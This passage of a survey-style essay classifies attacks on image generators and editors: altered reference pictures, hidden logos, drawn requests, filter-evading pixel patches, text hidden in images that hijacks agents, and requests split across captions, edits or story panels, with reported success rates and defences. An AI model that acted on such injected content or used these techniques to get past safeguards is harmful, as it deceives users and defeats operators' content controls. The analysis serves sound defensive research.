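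The attacker uploads a copy of the painting, altered so that a person can't tell it from the original. The service's image encoder produces an encoding of the copy that is similar to that of a forbidden picture. The attacker needs access to that encoder but not to the rest of the system, and many services use encoders that anyone can download. On the balloon service, a user might supply a landscape as a reference and get a picture full of red balloons.

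Chen and colleagues tested the attack with sexual content on several open models. An automated checker flagged at most 21.7% of each model's results when the user gave the reference picture a weight of 0.25, and at least 77% when the weight was 1. They also report getting forbidden pictures from two real services.

The attacker in this scenario aims to harm the company's reputation, rather than to obtain images, by convincing users that the service is biased towards sexual content. An output filter offers only partial protection, because a user who asks for a landscape and receives a warning about sexual content may reach the same conclusion. The user is both a victim of the attack and the means of carrying it out. Chen and colleagues call this a jailbreak because the service produces content that it is supposed to prevent, so an attack can be a jailbreak even when the user is not to blame.

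### The hidden logo

In the branding-injection study that Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, the user is again the victim, but the attack doesn't involve forbidden content. It affects people who make a picture with one service and edit it with another. Somebody hides a nearly invisible logo in the original picture. When the user later asks the second service to add an object, it may put the logo on that object. For example, a user who asks for a dog driving a car, without mentioning a brand, might get a dog in a Mercedes-Benz.

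Sun and colleagues studied two ways the logo could get into the picture. In the "phishing-based" scenario, the attacker runs a free or cheap image service. The service secretly changes the user's prompt to get a plain background, then adds the faint logo before returning the picture. In the "poison-based" scenario, the attacker publishes an altered image model that adds the logo by itself. A user who downloads and runs the model at home, perhaps to avoid untrustworthy services, gets the same kind of picture. In both scenarios, the editor is an ordinary commercial product that the attacker has not modified.

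The experiment used four well-known logos and two invented designs, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. One prompt in each pair generated a picture and the other edited it. Another model judged whether the logo was visible after editing. In the phishing-based test, the logo appeared in 52.3% of pictures edited with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of those edited with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, an average of 44.4%. Without the attack, the figure was 2.7%, so a default tendency to add famous brands does not explain the results.

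The headline figure for the poison-based attack, an average of 32.2%, counts an attack as successful only if the logo was imperceptible before editing and appeared afterwards. Without the requirement that it be imperceptible, the logo appeared after editing in 44.2% of cases with Gemini and 43.2% with GPT Image 1.5, about the same as in the phishing-based test. The poison-based figures exclude pictures in which the altered model failed to embed a logo, so the share of all its pictures that would lead to a successful attack is lower than 32.2%.

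Success depended heavily on what the user asked for. With a Mercedes-Benz logo hidden in the picture, Gemini showed the logo in 45% of cases when the user asked for a car and in 4% when the user asked for a bag. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose editing prompts closely related to the logos for their main tests, so the average of 44.4% is an estimate for related requests. The rate across everything people ask editors to do would be much lower, though it might still be enough for an attacker who distributes many pictures.

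The hidden logo also worked much better on a plain background than on a detailed one, where the rest of the picture interfered with it. Their defence therefore uses one model to find the plain areas of the background and another to redraw them before the picture reaches the editor. This works without advance knowledge of what logo might be there. The defence succeeded in 87.4% of cases against the phishing-based attack and 92.3% against the poison-based one, and the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before.

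These rates overstate the defence's effect, because Sun and colleagues counted every picture without a visible logo as a success. More than half of the phishing-based edits showed no logo even without the defence. When applied to the full set of pictures, the defence reduced the share with a logo from roughly 44% to 13%. That is still a large improvement, but it requires redrawing part of every user's picture.

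The table compares the attacks in which the person making the request has different roles.

| Attack | Role of the user | Who is harmed | What its source calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a copyrighted picture | Attacker | The copyright owner, and possibly the service | Jailbreak and prompt injection |
| Instruction hidden in a reply to an advertisement | Victim | The user | Prompt injection |
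| Altered reference picture | Victim who unknowingly carries out the attack | The service and the user | Jailbreak |
| Hidden logo | Victim | The user, and possibly the editor's reputation | Branding injection |

The hidden logo is not a jailbreak, because no operator forbids pictures of cars with badges and the attack doesn't have to get past a safeguard. Sun and colleagues suggest that the same method could carry more harmful content, but they tested only logos and harmless designs.

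### Can a logo be an instruction?

Sun and colleagues call their attack an injection and suggest that an editing model may detect the faint logo and "mistakenly consider it as the user's instruction". If they are right, the attack fits the usual description of an indirect injection quite well, because a stranger put something in the picture, the model treated it as part of the request, and the user got a brand they hadn't asked for. On this view, the classification depends on how the model treats the hidden material, and a model might treat a logo as an instruction even though a person wouldn't.

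Other researchers also count inputs that people can't read as injections. *DE-FIVE* (2026), which proposes a way to detect malicious pictures, classes altered pixels as indirect injection if they carry "latent instructions", meaning they cause a model to act on a prompt the user never supplied. In its example, an attacker alters the image of a résumé, and a manager asks an AI agent for a neutral summary of it. But this attacker starts with a specific instruction and looks for pixels that have the same effect, whereas the logo is only a faint picture that wasn't made from a written instruction.

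On the narrower view, a logo can't be an injected instruction because it contains no command. Damianakis and Psounis exclude alterations without a readable instruction from their taxonomy. The logo also fails the test in *Repeat-After-Me*, since the editor does the user's task and adds a detail to it. The user asked for a car without specifying a brand, so the editor had to fill in the design, and the hidden logo influenced the result.

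Several labels in Chang and colleagues' scheme suit the logo, which is hidden, relates to the user's topic, and leaves the user's task intact, but others don't. They call an injection conditional only if it contains an explicit condition. The logo contains none, although in practice its effect depends on what the user requests. They also ask whether a reviewer could understand the requested behaviour once it was exposed, but a reviewer who turned up the contrast would see only a Mercedes-Benz star, not a request.

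The experiments fit the view that the hidden logo acts as a hint better than the view that it acts as a command. A command to put a logo on whatever the user adds should work on a bag as well as on a car, yet the logo rarely appeared on bags. Well-known logos also succeeded more often than invented designs, which suggests that the editor used what it had learned about brands and their products. Neither result is conclusive, since a model might also fail to follow a command that made little sense. But image editors are meant to use hints from a picture. If a user's photograph clearly showed a Mercedes-Benz showroom, a Mercedes-Benz would be a sensible car to add. The hidden logo is an attack because a stranger put it there and the user can't see it.

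"Injection" is a fair name for this if it means slipping in content, but the evidence that the logo acts as a prompt is weak. The altered paintings of Chen and colleagues are a little closer to prompt injection, because the user chose a landscape as the model for the new picture and the service followed a different one. However, the altered pixels contain no instruction.

A request for a car with no badge would be a better test of the hidden logo. If the Mercedes-Benz star still appeared, and more often than without the hidden logo, the picture would have overridden the user's explicit request.

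## How should attacks that arrive in an input image be classified?

The term "visual attack" can cover several kinds of attack. A stranger's picture given to an image editor may contain a written request, such as text on a tablecloth, or a faint logo that contains no request. The term can also cover requests that users draw on their own pictures, and pixels that a program has altered so that a filter misjudges the result.

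These attacks divide into two types. A visual instruction is a request made through writing, arrows or other marks in the input image. Anyone who can see the marks clearly can usually work out what the attacker wants. An adversarial perturbation is a change that a program calculates to alter a model's behaviour, and nobody can read a request in it. Visibility does not determine the type, because writing can be very faint and a computed patch can be an obvious square of noise.

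On the balloon service, a user might upload a photograph of a party, draw an arrow to the space above the table and write "red balloon" beside it. Another user might type the request but upload a photograph whose pixels a program has adjusted so that the output filter misses the balloon in the finished picture.

### How each type acts on an editor

An older editor built on Stable Diffusion encodes the typed prompt with CLIP and handles the picture separately. No part of it reads writing in the picture, so it processes a note on the tablecloth only as a visual pattern. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* points out that two newer open editors, Qwen-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit, use a vision-language model, which reads text and pictures together, to produce the encoding that guides the drawing. The note then enters the same encoding as the typed words. Even if the user types nothing, the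 encoding contains the note's request, and a filter that reads only typed text has nothing to examine.

Every network that handles a picture first converts it into numbers. A perturbation is a small, calculated change to the pixels that can shift those numbers a long way, even if the network doesn't read any text in the picture. The effect depends on which network the attacker targets. The hijacking attack of Chen and colleagues targeted the encoder that guides the generator, so a user who supplied a landscape could get red balloons. A text filter would have passed the typed prompt, which was harmless.

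Other attackers alter the input image so that the editor draws what the user typed but the output filter fails to recognise it. A text filter can't detect the altered pixels either, but it can still check the typed request, so attackers who face both kinds of filter have to disguise the words as well.

### Requests drawn on the picture

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (February 2026, revised June 2026) describes an attack that leaves the text field empty and puts the whole request in the picture. The attacker circles or boxes the thing to be changed, writes or draws the change nearby, and connects the two with an arrow. The paper's test set, IESBench, contains 1,054 marked pictures in 15 categories of risk. Some categories concern harm to one person, such as exposing private information, and others concern harm to the public, such as tampering with evidence.

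The attack succeeded with an average of 85.7% of the pictures across four commercial editors. The rate was 80.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 70.3% on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 94.1% on Seedream 4.5 and 97.5% on the online version of Qwen-Image-Edit.

"Success" here means getting past the safeguards, even if the editor then produces a poor edit. A stricter measure in the same study, which counts only valid edits that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm, gave rates of 70.6% for Nano Banana Pro and 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro, which belongs to the same family as Nano Banana Pro, but this does not seem to have distorted the overall results. In a sample of edits from several models, Gemini 3 Pro rated 75.0% as high-harm, and human judges rated 75.1% as high-harm.

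The two stricter services had different weak points. GPT Image 1.5 let through 95.7% of the requests to tamper with copyright notices, compared with 41.3% for Nano Banana Pro. But it let through only 32.3% of the requests to reconstruct hidden information, such as a blurred face, compared with 74.2% for Nano Banana Pro. The 70.3% result is for GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI says the system around Images 2.5 analyses an input picture together with its prompt.

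Three open models that the researchers ran without filters scored 100%. This is a weak result, because an attack succeeds by getting past a safeguard, and these set-ups had none that could refuse. Typed requests would also have scored 100%. The share of valid, high-harm edits is more informative, since it depends on whether the model understood the marks and could carry out the edit. It ranged from 70.6% for BAGEL to 90.3% for a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit. Another open model, LongCat-Image, produced little harm in about 70% of cases. The researchers attribute this to its difficulty in following complicated marks, which suggests that an editor can be safer against drawn requests because it is worse at understanding them.

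### Putting the request into words

The defence in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* uses the vision-language model already inside the editor. Before any drawing starts, the model reviews the picture and the prompt in response to a fixed question and predicts whether the edited picture would be safe, appropriate and legal. The editor goes ahead only if the answer is favourable. The model reasons about the request in words, the idea being that developers have trained such models to recognise harmful requests mainly in text. On the balloon service, the model would have to work out that the arrow and the note mean "add a red balloon above the table", then apply the rule to that sentence.

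With this defence, the local Qwen-Image-Edit went from refusing none of the requests to refusing about a third, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66.9%. The study calls this comparable with leading commercial systems, and the rate is slightly lower than the 70.3% for GPT Image 1.5. But 61.7% of the attacks on the defended model still produced valid, high-harm edits, compared with 52.0% on GPT Image 1.5. The defence added about 3% to the running time and had similar effects on two other open editors.

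In a separate test on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the defence recognised 75% of the attacks, which is hard to reconcile with its refusing only a third in the main experiment. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, it recognised only about half, which is close to guessing. The defence was weakest against requests for false or misleading pictures that require up-to-date knowledge of the world to recognise. A model can describe such a request accurately but lack the information needed to identify the result as false.

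### Pixels that hide the result

A historical example of computed pixels comes from Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*. The attack's picture method targets the output filter supplied with Stable Diffusion. That filter converts a finished picture into an encoding v and compares it with the encodings c₁, c₂ and so on of a fixed set of forbidden concepts. It withholds the picture if, for any concept i,

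cos(v, cᵢ) > Tᵢ

where cos measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction and Tᵢ is the threshold for that concept.

The attacker types the forbidden request and supplies a picture for editing. A program has already adjusted the picture's pixels, too slightly for people to notice, so that the edited result scores below every filter threshold. Suppose the balloon service's filter withholds images that score above 0.30 for red balloons. An ordinary edit that adds a red balloon might score 0.35 and be withheld, while the same edit to the altered picture might show much the same balloon but score 0.28 and pass. The request for the balloon comes entirely from the typed text, and the altered pixels only affect the filter's check of the result.

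The calculation required access to the filter's internals. *Mirage* (2026) presents a newer attack on output filters that does not need this access, and reports that the image method in *MMA-Diffusion* does not get past the filter.

*MMA-Diffusion* also needs a new calculation for every picture. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced U3-Attack, which computes one patch and reuses it on many pictures. It is designed for image editors that redraw only a selected area. The patch lies outside that area, so it reaches the output filter almost unchanged, alongside the forbidden content. The patch can be visible because the attacker can remove it once the picture has passed the filter.

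U3-Attack achieved about four times the success rate of *MMA-Diffusion* on a commercial Runway editor with both a prompt filter and an output filter. This doesn't show how much the patch contributed, because the complete attack also replaces sensitive words in the prompt. Yan and colleagues stress that they needed no access to the generator's parameters, but they calculated the patch on Stable Diffusion's filter, whose parameters are public. Their attack is therefore black-box for the generator and white-box for that filter.

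### Writing in pictures for models that answer in text

Researchers have also put instructions in pictures to attack models that answer in text. In these studies the user is normally the victim. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, hid text in ordinary photographs by colouring it almost the same as the background. They sent the photographs to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and counted an attack as successful if the model produced the attacker's words instead of describing the scene. The best hiding method succeeded in up to 64% of cases. However, they sent each photograph without accompanying text, so the hidden instruction only had to override the model's tendency to describe pictures.

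*Repeat-After-Me* tests the harder case, in which the user has asked for something else. The attacker adds one line of text to the picture and uses a language model to refine the wording after each failure. When the goal was to make the target model issue a harmful command to a connected tool, the attack worked at least 47% of the time against the commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and at least 82% of the time against open models. In one demonstration, a picture posted in a public chat channel caused an AI agent to overwrite a file of instructions it later relied on.

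Older methods did much worse in the same tests. Conventional instructions written in the picture reached at most 18% on the commercial models. Pixel changes computed on one model and tried on another scored 0% on every model, open or commercial. *Repeat-After-Me* suggests that the number of possible outputs may explain why the pixel changes failed. A classifier has only a few possible answers, but a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible replies of length L, and the attacker needs a particular one. The same reasoning would explain why computed pixels have been more useful against output filters, which only release or withhold a picture.

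The paper also suggests that text-answering models tend to treat writing in a picture as information because they receive less training in following instructions from pictures. Image-editing models can't rely on this protection, because their developers want them to follow the arrows and notes that users draw. The marks alone don't show whether the user or a stranger made them.

*DE-FIVE* classifies an attack as a jailbreak if it comes from the user and as an indirect injection if it comes from a third party, so the same altered pixels could be either. The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" therefore don't distinguish readable requests from computed pixels.

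### Is the picture only a means of delivery?

PIAtlas treats an input image as a way to deliver an attack, so Damianakis and Psounis would label a stranger's plain order to add a balloon as instruction manipulation, whether it was typed or written on a tablecloth in the image.

There is a good argument for classifying attacks written in pictures the same way as attacks in text. Someone who writes on a picture can claim false authority, imitate a system message or invent an emergency, just as they could in an email. A separate set of classes for pictures would only repeat these. Wording also matters in pictures. Nagaraja and colleagues tried twelve wordings in large, bright letters, and the success rates ranged from 73% to 100%.

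But the channel can also affect whether a request succeeds. IESBench tested about a fifth of its requests in both typed and drawn form. The table shows the share that got past the safeguards and the share that produced a valid, high-harm edit.

| Editor | Past safeguards, typed | Past safeguards, drawn | High harm, typed | High harm, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
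| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (online) | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

If a picture merely carried the request, drawing the request instead of typing it should have made little difference. This was roughly true for Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream, which let most requests through in either form. With the other two editors, drawing the request raised the success rate by 25 and 36 percentage points. Their safeguards worked much better on typed requests than on drawn ones, though typed requests still succeeded nearly half the time.

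The experiment can't show which safeguard failed. A separate filter may have checked only the text field, which was empty. Or the editor's safety training may have covered typed requests better than drawn ones. That would be another case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in chatbots.

Drawing a request in an input image resembles obfuscation, which is already a class in PIAtlas, because it hides the request from a text filter while leaving the editor able to read it. One defence that Damianakis and Psounis list for obfuscation is to decode the text before checking it, and putting a drawing into words is a kind of decoding. Yet PIAtlas would label a request written in a simple cipher as obfuscation, while it records a drawn request only as a different form of delivery.

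Damianakis and Psounis could reply that they count something as a technique only if it acts on the model itself, not just on a detector or a human reader. By that test, a drawn request is only "delivery" if it gets past a separate text filter but the model would have treated the typed version the same way, whereas the picture is part of how the attack works if the model refuses the typed version and carries out the drawn one. Running the same pairs of requests with all outside filters switched off would settle which is the case. Outsiders can't do this on commercial services, but someone could do it on an open editor whose own model can refuse requests.

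### Can words replace arrows and marks?

Classifying a visual instruction by its text assumes that the instruction can be put into words. This was evidently possible for all 1,054 drawn requests in IESBench, which includes a typed version of each, partly for editors that don't accept marks. However, each request was built from a named action, such as adding or replacing, and a named target, which likely made it easy to put into words.

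Ordinary writing is the simplest case, because a program that recognises letters can copy "red balloon" from the tablecloth and a text filter can then check the words. An arrow adds a location, so a full transcript also has to include something like "above the left end of the table". Producing that transcript requires a model that understands the scene as well as the letters.

An image can convey a request through its layout, without any writing. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a blue balloon and a pot of red paint, with an arrow from the paint to the balloon. Most people would understand this as a request to make the balloon red. If the arrow pointed the other way, the meaning would be different even though the objects would be the same. A letter-recognition program would find no text in either picture. The request can still be put into words, but only after a person or program has interpreted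 how the arrow relates the objects.

Sketches are harder still. A user could draw the rough outline of a balloon at the exact size and place they want, then fill it in with red. The text "Add a red balloon here" captures the part that breaks the operator's rule, but not the precise shape or position. The editor may also treat the sketch as part of the scene rather than as an instruction. The failed attacks in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* include pictures of stick figures riding a horse, where the editor apparently kept the drawn figures as part of the scene.

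The look of the marks can also matter, even when their meaning stays the same. The researchers varied the colour, shape, size, font and language of the marks on seven pictures. Changing the colour or shape increased the share of valid edits by up to 50% for some editors and reduced it by up to a third for others. Non-English writing and handwriting-style fonts generally led to fewer valid edits. Seven pictures are too few for reliable percentages, but the results suggest that editors respond to features that a transcript leaves out.

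A written description of the image is usually enough to decide whether a request is forbidden, if it covers the marks and their arrangement as well as any writing. It is less adequate for predicting whether the attack will work. A useful record of a drawn attack would therefore include a transcript, which can go into the same classes as any other text, and a description of how the attacker presented the request.

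### Where computed pixels belong

Damianakis and Psounis leave computed patches out of PIAtlas because their taxonomy and collection of attacks contain only text, and a computed patch has no transcript. They do include meaningless strings of text, which they classify as obfuscation. For image generators, this separates two versions of the same technique, which exploits the way an encoder turns its input into numbers. An attacker can look for a pseudoword that a text encoder represents almost like "red balloon", or for a pattern of pixels that an image encoder represents almost like a picture of a red balloon.

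It makes more sense to classify both as adversarial perturbation and record which input the attacker altered and which component the alteration affects. The component matters because an attack that defeats one defence can still fail against another. Fooling the output filter doesn't help an attacker if concept removal has left the generator unable to draw a red balloon. Even if the attacker steers the generator into drawing one, the output filter may still recognise it.

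The table applies these distinctions to the main attacks that arrive in pictures.

| Attack | What the picture contains | What it acts on | Where the attacker's request is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* | Writing, arrows and marks | The editor and any safeguard that reads the request | In the picture |
| *Repeat-After-Me* | A line of writing | A model that answers in text | In the picture |
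| *MMA-Diffusion*, picture method | Pixels computed for that picture | The output filter | In the typed prompt |
| U3-Attack | A reusable computed patch | The output filter | In the typed prompt, with some words replaced |
| Altered painting (Chen and colleagues) | Pixels computed for that picture | The encoder that guides the generator | Not stated anywhere |

Computed pixels would arguably meet the conditions that Damianakis and Psounis set for a new class, if their taxonomy covered such attacks. An output filter doesn't prioritise or follow instructions, so none of the six decisions in PIAtlas describes how a patch defeats it. Several independent groups have published attacks of this kind. Computed patches also need different defences from written notes. *DE-FIVE* checks the balance between fine detail and broad shapes in a picture, and measures how much the picture's encoding changes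 when parts of it are covered. A clearly written note might show nothing unusual on either check, while a model that tries to put a picture's request into words will find no words in a computed patch.

Some attacks are close to the boundary between visual instructions and perturbations. An image containing the faint writing of Nagaraja and colleagues looks like an ordinary photograph to most people, but the writing is a visual instruction because increasing the contrast would reveal a sentence. The altered résumé in *DE-FIVE* contains a perturbation if no enhancement would reveal the attacker's original sentence, even though the pixels function as an instruction.

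## What if every part is harmless and only the combination is unsafe?

The balloon service allows pictures of red things and pictures of balloons. It forbids only red balloons, so a filter that checked colours and objects separately would never block anything. Some attacks exploit the same gap by spreading forbidden content across a picture and its caption, or across a series of edits, so that a safeguard that examines one piece at a time doesn't detect it.

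*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) studies the simplest version, in which two things are acceptable separately but unacceptable in the way they appear together in one image. Its test set has about 20,000 prompts built from 51 such pairs. The prompts use ordinary wording, so they contain no strange strings for a filter to detect. FLUX.1, an open model, had a defence rate of only 1.57%. The problem also appeared when people merged or edited pictures.

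### A picture and its caption

Pragmatics is the study of how context affects what people take words to mean. The words "It's red" don't name an object, but a viewer who sees them on a sign beside a black-and-white photograph of a balloon will understand that the balloon is red. Suppose the balloon service also forbids pictures that convey this. Neither the photograph nor the words break a rule alone, but the two together do.

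In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested pairs of this kind. Each of their 1,400 prompts described a scene and gave the words to appear on a sign in it. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the researchers discarded any in which the scene or the words were unsafe alone. They then kept the strongest tenth of what remained: 500 prompts on hate speech, 400 on physical harm, 300 on fraud and 200 on pornography. The results therefore concern severe cases and don't show how often ordinary captions make an image unsafe.

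They ran the prompts on seven open diffusion models and on DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The share of unsafe pictures ranged from 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion designed to avoid unsafe content, to 69.1% for OpenDalle. DALL·E 3's share was 68.2%, but OpenAI's filter stopped 23.1% of its pictures, and the 68.2% counts only the rest. As a share of all 1,400 prompts, the rate was about 52%.

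Safe Latent Diffusion scored low mainly because it spelled badly. It rendered only 3.3% of text fragments correctly, compared with 50.4% for DALL·E 3, and the words "It's red" can't add their meaning to a picture of a balloon if the model can't write them. The percentages are also rough, because GPT-4o judged the pictures and agreed with 74.3% of the labels that researchers gave 482 of them by hand.

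Existing prompt and image filters did little. Liu, Lai and colleagues mixed the 1,400 unsafe prompts with 5,600 harmless variants, so a filter that let everything through would have been right 80% of the time. The best existing prompt filter, OpenAI's moderation tool, reached 80.3% on hate speech, and the word lists used by two image services did slightly worse than no filter. On fraud, the best image filter classified 61.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 59.7% for letting every picture through.

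The researchers also gave language models worked examples and asked them to reason about each prompt. The best accuracy was 73.9%, which is lower than the accuracy of having no filter. The models may still be better than no filter, because accuracy alone doesn't show how many unsafe prompts they caught. A filter that caught every unsafe prompt but blocked a third of the harmless ones would score about 73%.

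The prompt filters received both halves of the combination in a single prompt but failed because they couldn't infer the combined meaning. No amount of reasoning would help a filter that examines only one half.

### When the writing is harmful by itself

A generator that spells well can also produce pictures of entire documents. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) distinguish "inscriptive" jailbreaks, which produce harmful writing inside an otherwise harmless picture, from "depictive" jailbreaks, in which the scene itself is harmful. If the balloon service also banned writing about red balloons, an inscriptive attack might produce a picture of a classroom with a paragraph about them on the blackboard.

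Their definition requires that

T(M(x)) ~ r

Here T extracts the writing from the picture M(x), r is the forbidden request, and ~ means that the writing conveys what r asked for. The generator must also compose the writing itself rather than copy text supplied in the prompt.

The researchers tested seven generators with 150 requests from two collections made for attacking chatbots. Their automated attack succeeded in 65.57% of cases on average, ranging from 42% for GPT Image 1 on one collection to 91% for HunyuanImage-3.0 on the other. Requests with no attack succeeded about 26% of the time. SneakyPrompt, which is designed to obtain forbidden scenes, succeeded about 29% of the time, and the best chatbot jailbreaks reached about 35%. GPT-4o labeled which attempts succeeded, and its labels matched those of human volunteers in 92.5% of the cases the volunteers checked.

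There is a good case for calling this a text attack that happens to produce a picture, although Ying and colleagues present it as a fundamentally new kind of misuse. The requests came from chatbot research, and T discards everything in the picture except the writing before anyone assesses the harm. The paragraph on the blackboard contains all the forbidden content.

But the picture also affects whether the attack works. When the researchers removed the scene description from their prompt, the success rate on Google's Nano Banana Pro fell from 68% to 41%. They explain that generators have trouble producing legible text without a suitable object to put it on. The picture also helped the text get past image filters, which mostly detect objectionable scenes. With LlavaGuard checking the images, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time on Nano Banana Pro.

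A more direct test would be to extract the writing from each finished picture and run an ordinary text filter on it. None of the eight existing defences in the study does this as a separate step. If this stopped most of the attacks, operators could treat them as a text problem that needs one extra step. The researchers did have a language model judge the intent of each prompt before the picture was generated. It caught 64 of 100 inscriptive attacks and wrongly blocked 4 of 200 harmless prompts.

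It seems best to record an inscriptive jailbreak as textual harm in a pictorial output. Such a jailbreak is usually not a combination of harmless parts. The paragraph about red balloons is still forbidden when someone copies it out of the picture, while "It's red" depends on the balloon for its meaning. Some forgeries fall in between. "School is closed tomorrow" is harmless in a notebook but could deceive people on a convincing official notice.

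### One request, several edits

Harmful writing in pictures had appeared before 2026. It made up most of the output in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks that unfold over several turns, although there the attacker supplied the words. The researchers split each request that image services refused into a first picture and one or more edits. A user of the balloon service might ask for a party with a grey balloon, then ask to change the balloon's colour.

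The researchers began with 150 requests on nine subjects, all refused by the four services they tested. A language model helped them turn these into 1,070 sequences, which inserted, deleted or changed parts of the picture. About four fifths of the sequences produced written slogans, and 19.3% involved only pictures. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the service didn't refuse and human judges considered the result harmful.

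| Service | Successful sequences | Requests obtained, in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% |

The abstract's claim of success in "over 60%" of cases holds only for GPT-4o if each sequence is counted separately. The last column is higher because it counts requests, and each request had at least four sequences. The study compares that column with chatbot jailbreaks such as role-play, none of which exceeded 14%. But each jailbreak had a single fixed wording, so the chain of edits probably had more chances per request.

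Results for slogans may not carry over to other pictures. When the edits changed pictorial elements instead of words or letters, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o but only 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four services tested are now old.

A newer attack divides the request between text and a picture instead of between turns. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the typed text only to identify the thing to be changed and a second picture to convey the change. For example, a user could upload a photograph of a grey balloon, type "the balloon", and add a drawing of a brush with red paint. Three people checked that neither the text nor the drawing revealed the full request in any of the 766 test cases.

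GPT Image 2 let 68.28% of these requests through and produced a valid, high-harm edit in 62.14% of cases. Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro let 91.38% through and produced such an edit in 62.01% of cases. GPT Image 2 let through about 2% of the requests in one risk category and all of them in another, so it evidently detects some split requests, or at least their results, and misses others.

Both attacks end with a single picture that breaks the rules, and a reliable output filter would withhold it however the attacker had asked for it, so splitting the request doesn't fully explain why either attack succeeds. Wang, Gao and colleagues blame safeguards that concentrate on the current turn and the request and do too little to check the picture about to appear.

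They tried asking each service to describe the picture and decide whether it was safe before drawing it. This stopped between 93% and 100% of 40 sequences that had previously worked on every service. A service that refused all edits would also score 100%, so this test doesn't measure how often the check would block ordinary users' harmless edits.

### A series of harmless pictures

An output filter that examines one picture at a time cannot stop an attack in which every picture is acceptable on its own. On the balloon service, the first picture in a story might show a black-and-white balloon, and the second a child with a sign saying "It was red". Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, studied picture stories that convey hatred of a group in this way. They cite the illustrated children's books of Nazi propaganda as a historical precedent.

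The researchers collected 55 hateful stories from an internet forum and rewrote each as two to five scenes that each looked ordinary on their own. They ran every story in two languages and three visual styles, three times on each of five Google and OpenAI models from 2025 and 2026. Of the 4,950 sessions, 4,717 produced a complete story. The failure rate ranged from 2.2% to 6.2% across models, which suggests that the services' own checks rarely blocked any one step.

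Human judges found 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful, depending on the model. GPT Image 2 had the highest rate. Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 had the lowest rates because they often garbled the Chinese writing that the stories depended on, not because they were safer. In English, their rates were 96.9% and 99.0%. As with the captions that Liu, Lai and colleagues tested, better spelling made the models easier to misuse.

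Leng and colleagues then tested detectors on 969 hateful stories and 990 harmless ones with similar scenes. The detectors received all of a story's pictures at once, either joined into one image or kept as an ordered set.

| Detector | Hateful stories found |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 7.3% |
| Q16 | 34.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% |
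| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing the story first | 80.2% |

Where a detector accepted both formats, the table gives its better result. Combining the pictures was not enough for the specialised safety tools, which are built to judge single images. Gemini did better when it had to describe the story in words before judging it.

Checking the user's prompts during the session worked best. Before each new picture, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed everything the user had asked for so far. It stopped 97.3% of the hateful stories and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture, it stopped 92.6% with no false alarms. Prompts may have been easier to judge because they often state things that a viewer would have to infer from the pictures.

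The main results don't include a test in which the same monitor read each prompt separately, so they don't show how much of the 97.3% came from combining the prompts and how much came from single prompts that already looked suspicious. The stories were also short, and the researchers wrote them specifically so that only the combination would be unsafe.

### What the jailbreak formula leaves out

Liu, Cui and colleagues' formula for a jailbreak maximises harm while limiting how obvious the request is. It has one input x and one picture M(x), which is sufficient for the sign beside the balloon, provided that whoever scores the picture considers the scene and the words together. If they score the two separately, the photograph gets 0 and "It's red" gets 0, so the total is 0.

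The red balloon story is harder to classify. With the same scales and threshold of 0.5 as in the earlier example, each of the two prompts might score 0.1 for obviousness, and each picture scores 0 for harm. If we apply the formula to each turn separately, the attack counts as having achieved nothing, yet anyone who looks at both pictures learns that the balloon was red.

A chain of edits raises a different problem. The grey balloon scores 0 and the edited one scores 1, so the harm does show up in the score of at least one turn. But the last prompt, which asks to make something red, doesn't determine the picture on its own. The same prompt would turn a photograph of a bicycle into a harmless picture of a red bicycle. M therefore has to depend on both the earlier picture and the latest prompt.

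Treating the whole session as a single input solves both problems but creates another. The two prompts for the story, read together, might have an obviousness of 0.9. The formula would then exclude the attack, even though the service let it through by checking each prompt separately. Harm has to cover everything the attacker obtains, while obviousness has to cover only what the filter examines at one time:

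maximise E[S_harm(y₁, …, yₙ)], subject to S_tox(xᵢ) < ε for every turn i

The x's are the prompts and the y's are the resulting pictures, which S_harm now scores together. S_tox still scores one prompt at a time against the threshold ε. If the service reads the whole conversation at each turn, the condition becomes S_tox(x₁, …, xᵢ) < ε, and the story no longer qualifies because it scores 0.9 at the second turn. Leng and colleagues made essentially this change by having their monitor read the accumulated prompts.

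### A category or an attribute?

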